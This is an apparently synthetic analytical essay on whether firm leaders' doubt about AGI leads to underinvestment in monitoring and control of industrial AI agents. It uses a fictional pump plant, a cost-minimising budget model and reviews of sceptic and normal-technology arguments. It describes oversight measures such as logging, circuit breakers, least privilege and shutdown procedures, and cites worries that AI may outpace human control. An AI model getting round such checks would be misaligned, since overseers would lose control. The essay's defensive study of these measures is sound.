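# How Beliefs about AGI Shape Safety Investment in Industrial Firms

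## What the question is and what would count as underinvestment

Manufacturers and infrastructure operators have begun to give work to AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks through software or machines with limited human direction. Some of the engineers and executives who run these companies doubt that anyone will soon, or ever, build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. It is an open question whether such doubt leads companies to spend too little on making their agents safe, and answering it requires a definition of "too little."

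An imaginary pump manufacturer has one large plant and a chief engineer who thinks AGI is decades away. Next month the plant will let AI agents change its production schedules. When a machine stops or a rush order arrives, the agents will read the order book, stock records and maintenance plan, then move jobs between lines without waiting for a planner. Vendors already pitch this kind of work to real firms. *AI Agents On the Machine Shop Floor* (Panchal, 2026), a vendor's article for a trade magazine, recommends AI for quoting, scheduling and quality reports. The chip maker NVIDIA (2026) has published a blueprint for agents that investigate production problems. It cites a Siemens estimate that unplanned downtime costs an average large plant in the sectors Siemens surveyed $253 million a year.

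Agents can also cause downtime, for example by scheduling a job on a line that lacks the tooling or postponing maintenance too many times. The chief engineer has to decide how much the firm will spend to prevent this, and opinions about AGI could affect that decision in more than one way. An engineer who dismisses all talk of AI risk as science fiction might leave the agents unmonitored. Another with the same doubts might trust the agents so little that a planner has to sign off on every schedule before it goes live. Or the insurer and the customers' contracts might determine the budget before anyone mentions AGI.

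### Firms, agents and safety spending

An industrial firm here means any company outside the frontier labs that uses AI in its operations or builds it into its products. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The pump maker probably rents its model from one of them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 20 teams that had deployed agents, 17 of which used closed commercial models. The pump maker therefore has little say over how its agents were trained to behave, but it does control what they are allowed to access and who monitors them.

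*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents on the market, includes only systems that do most of their tasks independently and turn to a person for critical decisions. A scheduling program that moves jobs itself can qualify, but one that only proposes a schedule for a planner to enter does not. The schedule is kept in office software, but the jobs on it run on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that control physical processes such as production lines and power grids. An agent that can write to OT can break a machine directly. A firm's exposure therefore depends on how many agents it runs and what authority they have.

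Safety investment means the money, staff and delay that a firm accepts in order to prevent, detect and recover from harmful behaviour by AI systems. For the pump plant's agents it would go on:

- testing before release, with engineers replaying last year's orders and breakdowns and comparing the agents' schedules with the planners' own;
- limited permissions, so that the agents can move jobs within the week but cannot cancel a maintenance stop;
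- logs of every instruction, tool call and change;
- live monitoring, by staff or by software that raises an alarm when the agents do something odd;
- approval steps, where a planner signs off any change that would be hard to undo;
- a shutdown procedure, including a way to run the schedule by hand that afternoon;
- incident response, meaning people who can restore the last good schedule, warn customers and find the cause.

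Agent monitoring is the part of this that involves recording and checking what agents do, during or after their work, and being able to stop them.

Much of the list matches advice that CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, issued in May 2026 with five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. According to the trade site TechInformed, the agencies advise operators to monitor an agent's tool calls, memory and internal reasoning as well as its inputs and outputs, and to require human approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), one of the partners, adds that organisations should introduce agents step by step and keep them to low-risk tasks. Following this advice takes little money but does take time, so the definition of safety investment should include delay. A plant that confines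 its agents to one line for six months has invested in safety even if its accounts don't show it.

A safety measure counts as investment whatever the motive behind it. Pan and colleagues also surveyed people who build agents, and concluded from 86 systems in production or pilot use that teams deliberately give up capability to keep control. In 68% of cases, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. The builders worried mainly about reliability, and few would have called a ten-step limit a response to AI risk, but it still protects the plant. The study measured practice rather than belief, and it drew many of its respondents from agent-building events and the researchers' professional networks, so a typical factory may look different.

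Older protections make underinvestment in AI safety harder to judge. Plants already spend heavily on functional safety, the engineering discipline of showing that control equipment fails in a way that does not injure people. An interlock that stops a press when someone opens the guard works just as well when an agent ordered the job. Money spent on the interlock years ago is not investment in AI safety, but the interlock reduces the harm an agent can do, so a firm with good interlocks may sensibly buy less of everything on the list above. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) draws a similar distinction for cybersecurity. Monitoring, threat detection and incident response are a running cost that lowers the chance of a breach, whereas the architecture a firm has inherited (access controls, separated data, containment) determines how much damage a breach does.

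### Four beliefs that people run together

Someone who "doesn't believe in AGI" may be rejecting one or more of four claims that people tend to mix up: that AGI is feasible, that it is near, that present agents are capable, and that AI is hard to control. Anyone who thinks AGI is near must also think it feasible, but otherwise a person can accept or reject each claim separately.

A plant manager who says AGI will not arrive "in my lifetime" could mean that today's kind of language model cannot reach human-level intelligence, that industry will be slow to change, or that machines will never think. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes the first two views. It reports that the researcher Yann LeCun holds the first but still expects human-level AI within several years or a decade, though possibly much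 later. It also describes economic sceptics, who may expect very capable systems soon and still think that factories and offices will take until the 2040s or later to change much.

Estimates of when AGI will arrive depend on how it is defined. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI and closely related terms, from doing most economically valuable work to automating scientific research. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116, 69 years later, for "full automation of labor". In early 2026, forecasters on the platform Metaculus, using a less demanding definition, put AGI at about 2033. The pump maker's chief engineer, whose answer was "decades away", would have been in the mainstream of AI researchers in 2023 under either of the survey's wordings. All of these figures measure what people believe and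 don't show what anyone spends.

Beliefs about what AI can do now bear most directly on the scheduling decision. The engineer has more or less declared theirs already, since nobody hands a plant's schedule to software they think is useless. Believing that an agent is capable gives reasons both to lower and to raise the safety budget, because a capable agent makes fewer mistakes per task but therefore gets more tasks and wider authority.

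Control is the most muddled of the four. People often hear "AI is hard to control" as a claim about machines with purposes of their own, and answer that AI systems will have no goals of their own and people can always switch them off. This tool view is separate from doubt that AGI is feasible, and surveys can measure the two separately. Even if the tool view is right, most of the plant's problems remain. An off switch helps only if someone notices the problem, and an agent with no goals can misread a stock record at two in the morning and reshuffle three days of work before the first planner arrives.

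Sarma and colleagues make the related point that dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, may arrive before AGI, however AGI is defined. Someone who is right to doubt AGI can therefore still be badly wrong about agents. Below, "doubter" means a person or firm that thinks AGI is infeasible or distant, and "believer" means one that thinks it is feasible and near. These labels don't cover the other beliefs, and a firm that has declared neither view is "unstated".

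There is one good reason for beliefs about how soon AGI will arrive to affect this year's safety budget: a monitoring system takes time to build and is then used for years. An engineer who expects the agents of 2029 to be far more capable than today's has a reason to buy a bigger system now, while one who expects slow progress has a reason to buy for the agents already in the plant. If the second engineer is wrong, the plant's monitoring will be inadequate for its later agents.

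### A model of how much to spend

Underinvestment here means spending less on safety than the amount that would minimise the total of safety spending and expected loss. Economists of computer security have worked with this idea for two decades. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model in which a firm can spend money to reduce the probability of a data breach, with each further dollar helping less than the one before. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to the model, applies it to a fictional maker of household appliances. If a breach of one of its databases would cost $100 million and has a 20% chance of happening, the expected loss is $20 million. On the guide's assumptions, the first million dollars of protection halves that loss, saving $10 million. The fourth million saves only $1 million, which is what it costs, so the firm stops there.

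*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) carries the same reasoning over to the actions of AI agents. A simple version fits the pump plant. Let a be the number of agents, p the chance that any one of them causes a serious failure in a year, and L the loss from a failure. With no safety spending the plant expects to lose a·p·L a year. Let m be the yearly safety budget and k a measure of how well the money works. The plant's total yearly cost is then

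a·p·L·e^(−km) + m

The left-hand term is the loss that remains after spending m, and it shrinks by the same proportion with every further dollar. To find the best budget, compare one more dollar of spending with the loss it prevents. At a budget of m, the next dollar prevents k·a·p·L·e^(−km) dollars of loss. The firm should go on spending until that figure falls to 1, which happens at

m = (1/k)·ln(k·a·p·L)

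The formula applies when k·a·p·L exceeds 1. That product is the loss prevented by the first dollar spent, so if it is 1 or less, the best budget is zero.

Suppose, for illustration, that the plant runs 100 agents, each with a 2% chance of a serious failure in a year, and that each failure costs $500,000. Without any safety spending, the expected loss is $1 million a year, less than half a percent of the downtime cost in the Siemens estimate. Let k be 1 per $100,000, so that every $100,000 of safety spending cuts the remaining loss by about 63%. The first dollar prevents $10 of loss. The best budget is $100,000 × ln 10, or about $230,000, which leaves $100,000 of expected loss, for a total cost of about $330,000.

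Suppose instead that the chief engineer puts the chance of failure at 0.5%. The expected loss would then be $250,000, and the same formula would give a budget of about $92,000. But because the agents still fail at the true rate, the remaining loss is $400,000. Adding the budget brings the total to about $492,000, so the mistake costs the firm about $161,000 a year. A smaller plant with 25 agents, whose engineer has the failure rate right, has a true expected loss of $250,000. It also spends about $92,000, which is the right amount for that plant.

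| Plant | Agents | True p | Believed p | Safety spending | Remaining loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct belief | 100 | 2% | 2% | $230,000 | $100,000 | $330,000 |
| Believes p too low | 100 | 2% | 0.5% | $92,000 | $400,000 | $492,000 |
| Believes p too high | 100 | 2% | 8% | $369,000 | $25,000 | $394,000 |
| Correct belief, fewer agents | 25 | 2% | 2% | $92,000 | $100,000 | $192,000 |

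The plant that guesses the failure rate four times too high wastes about $64,000, well under half of what the plant that guesses four times too low wastes. This is because an overcautious firm loses at most the extra budget, while preventable losses grow faster and faster as the budget shrinks. If the engineer believed the failure rate was 0.2%, they would decide to spend nothing, and the plant would bear the whole $1 million. An engineer who is unsure of p should favor the larger budget.

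Beliefs about control affect the best budget through k as well as p. If it took $200,000 rather than $100,000 to cut the loss by 63%, the best budget would rise to about $322,000, because the firm would need more of a less effective measure. If it took $1 million, the best budget would be zero, since no safety measure would pay for itself. Someone convinced that AI is nearly uncontrollable can therefore spend as little as someone convinced that it needs no control. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) describes a close parallel in data security, where for some kinds of protection the best spending is zero both for data that is already safe and for data that is nearly impossible to defend.

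The exponential curve is an assumption made for convenience, and a different form can give a different budget. Choi's model also gives a best budget of zero when potential losses are small, but above that threshold the budget grows in direct proportion to how widely the firm uses AI. A plant with a quarter of the agents should then spend a quarter as much, about $58,000 instead of $230,000, whereas the exponential model gives $92,000. Which estimate is closer for a given plant depends on what it buys. One logging system can serve 25 agents or 100 at much the same price, but human approvals cost more with every agent. In both models, the right budget depends on exposure.

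### Reading a budget from outside

Gordon and Loeb showed that for two broad families of curves, the best budget never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss, which managers can use as a rule of thumb. Maryland Smith's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) reports that both men still recommend this ceiling in an age of AI-driven attacks. Other researchers have found curves for which the best budget exceeds the ceiling, but under the exponential model it does not.

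The 37% figure is a maximum, so it doesn't establish how little spending counts as underinvestment. A firm also has to apply it to its own estimate of the loss, which may be too low. The engineer who believes p is 0.5% expects to lose $250,000, spends 37% of that, and can tell the board that the plant is at the top of the recommended range. But that spending is only 9% of the true expected loss.

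Outsiders have the same problem. Suppose a researcher learns that a company whose executives dismiss AGI spends $92,000 a year on agent safety. The company may run 100 agents and misjudge their risk, or run 25 and judge it correctly. The researcher can't tell whether the company is neglecting safety without also knowing its exposure. This matters when comparing doubters with believers, because the two may run different numbers of agents. If doubters run fewer, they should spend less, and a survey that recorded only budgets would make prudent firms look careless.

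The agents' authority matters as well as their number. The pump plant's 100 agents might all draft schedules for a planner, or five of them might be able to stop a line. Handovers between agents matter too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an illustration in which each handover loses 3% of what remains of the person's original intent, so about 14% is lost after five handovers and about 26% after ten. Two plants with the same number of agents can therefore have very different values of p, depending on how the agents are connected.

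The best safety budget also depends on whose losses are counted. If each failure at the pump plant cost its customers another $500,000 in late deliveries, the best budget for the plant and its customers together would be about $300,000, roughly $70,000 more than the best budget for the plant alone. Gordon and Loeb treat such spillovers as a cause of chronic underinvestment in cybersecurity. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) compares actual safety spending with the levels that would maximise a whole industry's profits or the market's welfare. In its model, which covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, competing firms that rent a model generally spend more on safety than would be best for their industry's profits, while the company that supplies the model may spend too little because it cannot collect the full value of a safer product. These gaps would exist even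 if every executive had perfect beliefs, so the right benchmark for a question about belief is the firm's own loss, correctly estimated.

Correct estimates are scarce. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* states that nobody has measured the parameters of its model of agent costs, and says harm per unreviewed action should be measured first. Gordon and Loeb list obstacles in cybersecurity that apply here almost unchanged: probabilities are extremely uncertain, catastrophic losses are hard to price, and the savings from an attack that never happened are invisible. The pump plant can at least keep logs. Without them it cannot reconstruct what its agents did, so it cannot estimate p or tell whether $92,000 is too little. A firm that skimps on monitoring because it believes agents seldom fail also fails to collect the evidence that would correct that belief.

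Attributing a shortfall in safety investment to doubt about AGI requires data on the firm's safety budget, its exposure, and its decision-makers' beliefs, as well as an estimate of how often agents fail. Most available evidence covers either beliefs or practices, but not both in the same firms.

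## The case that doubting AGI leads firms to neglect agent safety

According to the neglect argument, an engineer's belief that AGI is decades away affects the budget even if the engineer never mentions AGI when drawing it up, because the belief shapes how the engineer thinks of agents. The chief engineer of the imaginary pump plant sees the new scheduling agents as one more piece of software, to buy, test and maintain like the order system and the accounts package. The plant can then end up with too small a safety budget without anyone deciding to neglect safety.

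### From an opinion to a budget

Classing agents as ordinary software lowers the engineer's estimate of p, the chance that an agent causes a serious failure in a year. The plant has no failure record for agents, so the engineer uses the record of the software it already runs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes a cluster of AI experts who also regard AI as comparable to other software and think it is easy to switch off. Believing that agents are easy to switch off also lowers the estimate of L, the loss from each failure, because a failure that someone stops at once causes little loss. The spending model multiplies p by L, so halving either estimate has the same effect on the budget.

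Firms also check ordinary software in standard ways, such as acceptance tests. These tests rely on the program giving the same output for the same input months later, and on a clerk being at the screen to notice an absurd figure before anyone acts on it. Both conditions are less likely to hold for agents. A language model can answer the same question differently on different days, its supplier may replace it with a newer version, and the agent may be moving jobs between production lines on a Sunday night when no one is watching. The same test therefore provides less safety than it did for the order system, so the engineer is overestimating k, the effectiveness of safety spending.

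These misjudgements make the safety budget, m, too small and leave particular gaps in it. Few people set money aside for behaviour they don't expect. The plant pays for testing and staff training but not for live monitoring or a rehearsed shutdown, the measures that limit the damage once something has gone wrong.

Firms set budgets once a year, but agents improve substantially between budgets. One frontier-lab scientist quoted in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) planned on the assumption that the length of task an agent can complete with a 50% success rate would double every four months, or grow eightfold in a year. As agents manage longer tasks, the plant gives them more work and authority, which raises L and the number of agents, a, while m stays at the level the board set.

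The table gives illustrative numbers for these steps, using the 100-agent plant from the earlier example. An engineer who overestimates k believes that $50,000 of safety spending will achieve what actually takes $100,000.

| What goes wrong | Safety budget | Total yearly cost | Cost above the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $230,000 | $330,000 | $0 |
| Engineer believes p is 0.5% | $92,000 | $492,000 | $161,000 |
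| Engineer believes k is twice its true value | $150,000 | $373,000 | $43,000 |
| Both errors | $80,000 | $528,000 | $197,000 |
| No errors, but agents double to 200 and the budget stays the same | $230,000 | $430,000 | $31,000 |
| Both errors, and agents double to 200 | $80,000 | $975,000 | $575,000 |

On these figures, an annual budget does little harm by itself. Believers have annual budgets too, and a plant with correct beliefs loses only $31,000 by failing to adjust when its number of agents doubles. The same growth makes the doubter's misjudgement almost three times as expensive. Most of the loss comes from the failure rate that the engineer took from ordinary software, so the argument depends on the claim that doubters actually do this.

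### Sceptics, deniers and the climate comparison

Yampolskiy (2021), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the claim most directly. He writes in *AI Risk Skepticism* that "misplaced skepticism has negative impact on allocating sufficient resources" for making intelligent systems safe. He compares it to climate change denial, which delayed government action for years, but expects delay to be more dangerous with AI. The climate warms by a few degrees in a century, whereas a sudden jump to superintelligence would be like a rise of 100 degrees in a week. Field also draws the parallel with climate skepticism, but warns that undue alarm does harm too.

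Yampolskiy distinguishes sceptics from deniers, two groups that the neglect argument tends to merge. Sceptics doubt the risk from future superintelligent systems, and Yampolskiy considers that label reasonable because nobody can yet test such systems. Deniers reject any concern, even about systems already in use. A chief engineer who thinks AGI is decades away is at most a sceptic in this sense, and becomes a denier only by deciding that the firm's scheduling agents are harmless too. The neglect argument is that people gradually move from scepticism to denial.

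The climate comparison is weaker for a factory than for a government. A company's managers can ignore its emissions at little cost to the company because the harm is spread across everyone, but a misbehaving agent mostly harms the plant that runs it. The plant's engineers therefore have a financial reason to find out the agent's true failure rate.

Yampolskiy also calls it implicit denial when people accept the science but fail to act on it. By that definition, any firm that accepts the risk but still underinvests is in denial, so no evidence could disprove the claim that denial causes underinvestment. Testing the claim requires measuring a firm's beliefs separately from its spending.

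Reluctance to take precautions may also cause the doubt. Yampolskiy's list of reasons for AI risk scepticism includes the fear among people in the AI industry that any concession will bring a "safety overhead" and make them less competitive. A plant manager with a deadline could likewise come to doubt the risk because the precautions are a nuisance. Doubt and low spending would then occur together, but changing the manager's mind about AGI would not increase safety spending.

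In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of sceptical arguments, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reply to the view that the danger is too far off to worry about. They compare waiting to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already on fire, and point out that safety methods may take longer to develop than AGI. They also quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compares designing safety mechanisms for AGI today to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. His objection is fair for some AGI research, but it doesn't apply to a plant that will start using agents next month.

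The same survey includes a more practical objection from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. He expects AI systems to fail in small ways before they fail catastrophically, and expects people to learn from the small failures. A factory could well learn this way. The pump plant might start with a low estimate of p, suffer two or three bad schedules, and raise its budget. But it would need monitoring to notice those failures and trace them to the agents, and monitoring is one of the things the doubter left out.

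Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also suggest that without established techniques for aligning AI, companies "will simply not bother" to look after their customers' wellbeing. In the spending model, this neglect comes from a low k, which would affect believers in AGI as much as doubters.

Journalists and commentators have made the case to a wider audience. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, accuses one camp of critics of "staring at the floor of AI's current abilities" and so missing the harms that come as AI improves. Newton's example is an interview in which Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, discussed attackers' use of generative AI. Moses said attempted attacks on the company had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million in six or seven months, but he didn't say how much of the rise was due to AI.

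In a guest article for VentureBeat, the AI researcher Louis Rosenberg argues that denial "will only make us less prepared for the risks." He is mainly criticising the public and pundits who call AI a bubble. The article cites a Deloitte survey in which 85% of organisations had increased their AI investment in 2025 and 91% planned to do so again in 2026. Companies were generally buying AI despite the pundits' doubts, which fits the neglect argument in one respect, since mistaken doubt does little harm in a firm with no agents. But the survey figures cover AI spending in general, and none of these writers measured what any firm spent on safety.

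### Doubting AGI without trusting agents

The main objection to the neglect argument is that people can doubt AGI without thinking agents are harmless. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, is a well-known example. Marcus told Newton that generative AI is extremely unlikely to be the technology that delivers powerful AI, but he also wants a dedicated AI regulator and has written that nobody can guarantee that a given system will be honest or harmless. *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, his reply to Newton's essay, accepts some of the essay's points but complains that it reduces him to a stereotype. Someone with these views who ran the pump plant would presumably choose a high value for p.

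The objection is logically correct, so the neglect argument can hold only as a claim about how organisations behave. A firm could act on the faulty inference in at least two ways without any one person believing it.

Doubt about AGI can lead a firm to neglect agent safety by affecting how it classifies agents. If an engineer who doubts AGI says that agents are just software, the purchasing department reviews them under its software procedure, which includes no question about what happens when a product does something nobody asked for. Two years later, the engineer may have left or changed their mind about AGI, but the agents will still be classified as software.

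Doubt about AGI can also lead to neglect by changing how people in a firm talk about risk. "AI risk" can mean a rogue superintelligence or an agent that cancels a maintenance stop, and a manager who finds the first ridiculous may dismiss both. Yampolskiy describes sceptics who reject the whole case for AI risk because they have met only weak versions of it. If the subject is embarrassing, a junior engineer who is worried about the agents may not mention it.

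Field and colleagues provide some evidence that workplaces differ in this way. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers about AI systems that could contribute to developing frontier AI models. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs, four had left such labs, nine were academics, three came from elsewhere in industry and two from nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen expressed some version of the fear that AI will develop faster than people can understand or control it, which Field and colleagues call adaptation lag.

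All the lab participants said that their colleagues regularly discuss AI that improves itself. One scientist among them said this happens "even if people in the labs are not believers in AGI", and that the people at the top encourage it, while academics avoid the topic for fear of losing funding. A professor described scepticism as "a cultural thing in academia", where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. Another academic said that anyone who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

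If the lab scientists are right, an employer can get people who doubt AGI to talk about AI risk by making such discussion normal. That supports the idea that an organisation's habits matter more than its members' private opinions. It also weakens the rest of the neglect argument, because a factory whose staff doubt AGI could have the same habits if its management wanted them.

The study contains no evidence about industrial firms. Its three industry participants were two research scientists at large technology companies and a start-up founder, and the questions were about automated AI research rather than monitoring agents. The interviews recorded beliefs and accounts of workplace conversations, but not budgets. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part, and they found ten of the 25 through referrals and professional contacts. One researcher developed the interview codes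 alone. Some participants thought that people who already believe in AGI tend to join the labs, which could explain part of the contrast between labs and universities.

The interview remark closest to ordinary business came from a professor from China, who described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented" and interested in making money rather than in grand scenarios. Many manufacturers probably think about AI in the same way. That doesn't mean they also skip the monitoring, and the professor offered no view on whether they do.

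### What managers' beliefs did in other fields

Researchers have studied managers' beliefs and protective decisions together in cybersecurity and climate adaptation. In *Toward a better understanding of SMB CEOs' Information Security Behavior*, Barlette, Gundolf and Jaouen (2015) surveyed 177 chief executives of French firms with fewer than 250 employees. They asked how vulnerable the executives thought their firms were, how severe they thought a breach would be and whether they thought protective measures work. These beliefs correspond roughly to p, L and k in the spending model. The researchers estimated how strongly each belief predicted an executive's intention to improve security.

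Perceived vulnerability had a standardised effect of 0.232, meaning that executives who felt one standard deviation more vulnerable had an intention to act about 0.23 standard deviations stronger, with their other answers held equal. The belief that protective measures work had a slightly larger effect (0.292), and confidence in one's own ability to act had a slightly smaller one (0.189). The effect of perceived severity (0.056) was too small to distinguish from zero. Oddly, executives who thought protection costly were more inclined to invest in it, perhaps because they had already looked into the price. The model explained 18.5% of the variation in intentions.

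If the same holds for AI agents, a plant manager's safety budget will depend more on how likely a failure seems and whether monitoring seems to work than on how bad the worst case would be. Whether managers believe or dismiss warnings of catastrophe might then have little effect on safety spending.

Barlette and colleagues measured intentions, which require no spending. An earlier survey by Lee and Larsen also recorded purchases of anti-malware software. Among the 239 executives in that survey, perceptions of the threat and of the available remedies all had significant effects on the decision to adopt the software, according to a review table by Liang (2019). Barlette and colleagues note that nearly 60% of those executives were information systems experts, who may link belief to action more closely than the average factory manager.

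The cybersecurity surveys measured how managers saw the danger to their own firms, but not whether beliefs about AGI affect that view. The neglect argument needs this link, because a belief about AGI has to change a manager's view of the danger before it can change the budget. Suppose a manager who is one standard deviation more doubtful about AGI rates the firm's vulnerability to its agents 0.3 standard deviations lower. If doubt works only through perceived vulnerability, and the French estimate applies, the manager's intention to act will be 0.3 × 0.232, or about 0.07, standard deviations weaker. A survey of 177 firms would be too small to distinguish an effect of that size from chance.

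Belief in climate change is a closer match for belief in AGI, because both concern a general claim about the world. *Do Firms Adapt to Climate Change?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2020) followed the local sites of US public companies from 1990 to 2012 and found that companies cut jobs and closed sites in counties where temperatures had been abnormally high for five years. On average, each extra degree Fahrenheit reduced a county's share of a company's employment in that state by 0.145 percentage points.

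The response was stronger in companies headquartered in counties where more people believe in climate change. For every one-point rise in the researchers' index of local belief, an extra degree reduced the employment share by a further 0.089 points and the share of sites by a further 0.093 points. Companies whose filings mentioned climate change also responded more strongly, but this difference disappeared when the researchers measured heat by the number of hot days instead of average temperature.

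These results show that real decisions correlate with belief, but they measure belief indirectly, using a 2015 survey of the public in the headquarters county. Counties with different views on the climate also differ in politics and income. The companies also closed sites in hot counties, which reduces exposure, but did not spend money on protection. The pump plant would similarly reduce its exposure by withdrawing some of its agents. The equivalent finding for AI would be that firms that take agent risk seriously run fewer agents, so they might have modest safety budgets.

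Managers' beliefs about distant risks may also be too unsettled to guide a budget for long. LMU Munich's *Global warming expectations of German firm representatives are overly optimistic* (2025) reports that Dominik Schober and Claudia Schmiedeberg found most of the business representatives they surveyed were very uncertain about climate change, knew little about it and seemed easy to influence. Their study measured beliefs but not spending. If opinions about AGI are as unsettled, one good presentation could change a doubter's view, and a survey might record a belief the manager didn't hold a month earlier.

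An experiment can avoid some of these difficulties by randomly choosing which firms' beliefs to try to change. *Firms' Climate Expectations and Adaptation Plans* (Garbarino, Pavanello and von Schickfus, 2025) is a registered experiment of this kind with about 6,000 German manufacturers, due to run until the end of December 2026. Half of the firms receive a projection of how much heavier extreme rainfall will become in their district over the next 15 years, while the rest receive general figures on past rainfall in Germany. The researchers compare the two groups' expectations of damage and their plans for insurance and protective investment.

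Researchers could adapt the German trial to AI agents by giving one group of firms a credible forecast of AI capabilities and another group general facts about the technology, then asking each firm how much it plans to spend on monitoring. A third group could receive failure rates for agents like their own, to test whether information about agents changes budgets more than information about AGI. Because the German trial records plans, researchers would also have to ask the firms a year later what they had bought.

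## The case that doubters are more careful and believers hurry

An engineer who doubts AGI may be wary of the agents already in the plant, rather than trusting them as the neglect argument assumes. The mistakes that language models make may be why the engineer thinks they will never reach human-level intelligence, and those mistakes are also a reason to keep agents away from the production lines. An executive who expects AGI within a few years, however, may fear being left behind and put agents to work before the controls are ready.

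A wary chief engineer at the imaginary pump plant would run fewer agents and check each one more closely. Suppose the plant has 25 agents instead of 100, and the engineer puts each agent's chance of a serious failure at 8% a year when the true figure is 2%. By the formula given earlier, the plant would spend about $230,000 a year on safety, as much as a plant with 100 agents and correct beliefs, or $9,200 per agent instead of $2,300. The wary plant wastes about $64,000 a year and gives up whatever the other 75 agents would have earned, but it does not underinvest in safety.

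### A doubter's programme for control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain how someone can doubt superintelligence and still want tight control of AI. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which were transformative but took decades to change the economy. They think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. They also expect the threshold for AGI to keep moving, because automation changes which tasks are economically valuable. These views make them doubters in the sense used here.

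They argue against a sudden leap by separating progress in AI methods from the development of products and their adoption. A new method can appear overnight, but firms then have to develop applications and reorganise work around them. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric motors had barely raised productivity, because factories first had to change their layouts, training and organisation of work. Learning is also slow where mistakes have serious consequences. The game-playing system AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could expand road testing only as fast as safety allowed.

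Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may speed up AI research, but they expect automation to increase gradually, with no single moment when AI starts to improve itself explosively. They also question the usual picture of superintelligence, which ranks animals, people and machines on one scale of intelligence. They think the quality that matters for safety is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People gain power from their tools, so the relevant comparison is between AI and people who use AI.

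They expect people to keep control of AI mainly for commercial reasons. Poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using, and organisations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at lesser tasks. If a robot broke traffic laws because someone asked it to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible", it would be redesigned long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Their main commercial example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and did well, while Uber sold its self-driving unit. Cruise, which had deployed more aggressively, lost its licence and headed for closure.

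The car companies are a small sample, and the comparison covers safety practices and commercial results but not beliefs about AGI. Regulators could also take away a car company's licence, whereas nobody licenses the pump plant's scheduling agents. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies often race to cut safety when the harm falls on other people, as steamboat, mining and meatpacking firms did. Their commercial argument therefore applies better to the pump plant, which suffers most of the harm from its own agents' mistakes, than to a chemical works beside a town.

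They reject two common approaches to control. One is to rely on the model's training to make it behave. The other is to have a person approve every action, which they think either turns into rubber-stamping or loses out to a less safe competitor. They recommend a range of protections in between, many of them from cybersecurity and the engineering of other hazardous systems. The right-hand column below applies some of them to the pump plant.

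| Protection | What it does | Example at the pump plant |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Tests the system against its goals, before release and at intervals | Engineers replay last year's breakdowns every quarter |
| Monitoring | Alerts people when behaviour departs from what they expect | An alarm sounds when agents move far more jobs than planners ever did |
| Fail-safe | Puts the system in a safe state after a malfunction | The lines follow the last approved schedule |
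| Circuit breaker | Stops the system when a measure passes a set limit | Agents lose write access after cancelling three jobs in a shift |
| Least privilege | Gives the system only the access its task needs | Agents can read the maintenance plan but not edit it |
| Reversible actions | Lets people undo changes | Planners can restore any earlier schedule |
| Escalation | Sends uncertain or risky decisions to a person | A planner decides whether a rush order displaces a major customer |

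An engineer can adopt all of these without any opinion about AGI. They also suit a firm that rents its model, because none of them requires retraining it. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on limiting the power that AI systems have. They say that people who fear superintelligence concentrate instead on making the systems' goals safe, because those people doubt that anyone can stop very capable systems from gaining power.

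The essay is a recommendation, however, and contains no data on what doubting firms do. Managers may also remember the title and forget the protections. In his keynote to a machine learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) complained that people hear the word "normal" and assume they know what it means. He added that he and Kapoor are not AI sceptics and do not put AI in a class with hammers and toothbrushes. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. A manager who likes the essay for that reason could easily treat agents as ordinary software, as the neglect argument predicts.

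### What changed in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor kept their framework in 2026 but stated its limits more explicitly. In May they published *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, partly in reply to readers who accepted their economics but not their views on safety. They explained that their argument about slow adoption was never meant to cover misuse, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organisation to change how it works. The pump plant can therefore limit the risk from its own agents by introducing them slowly, but this won't stop an intruder from using AI to attack the plant.

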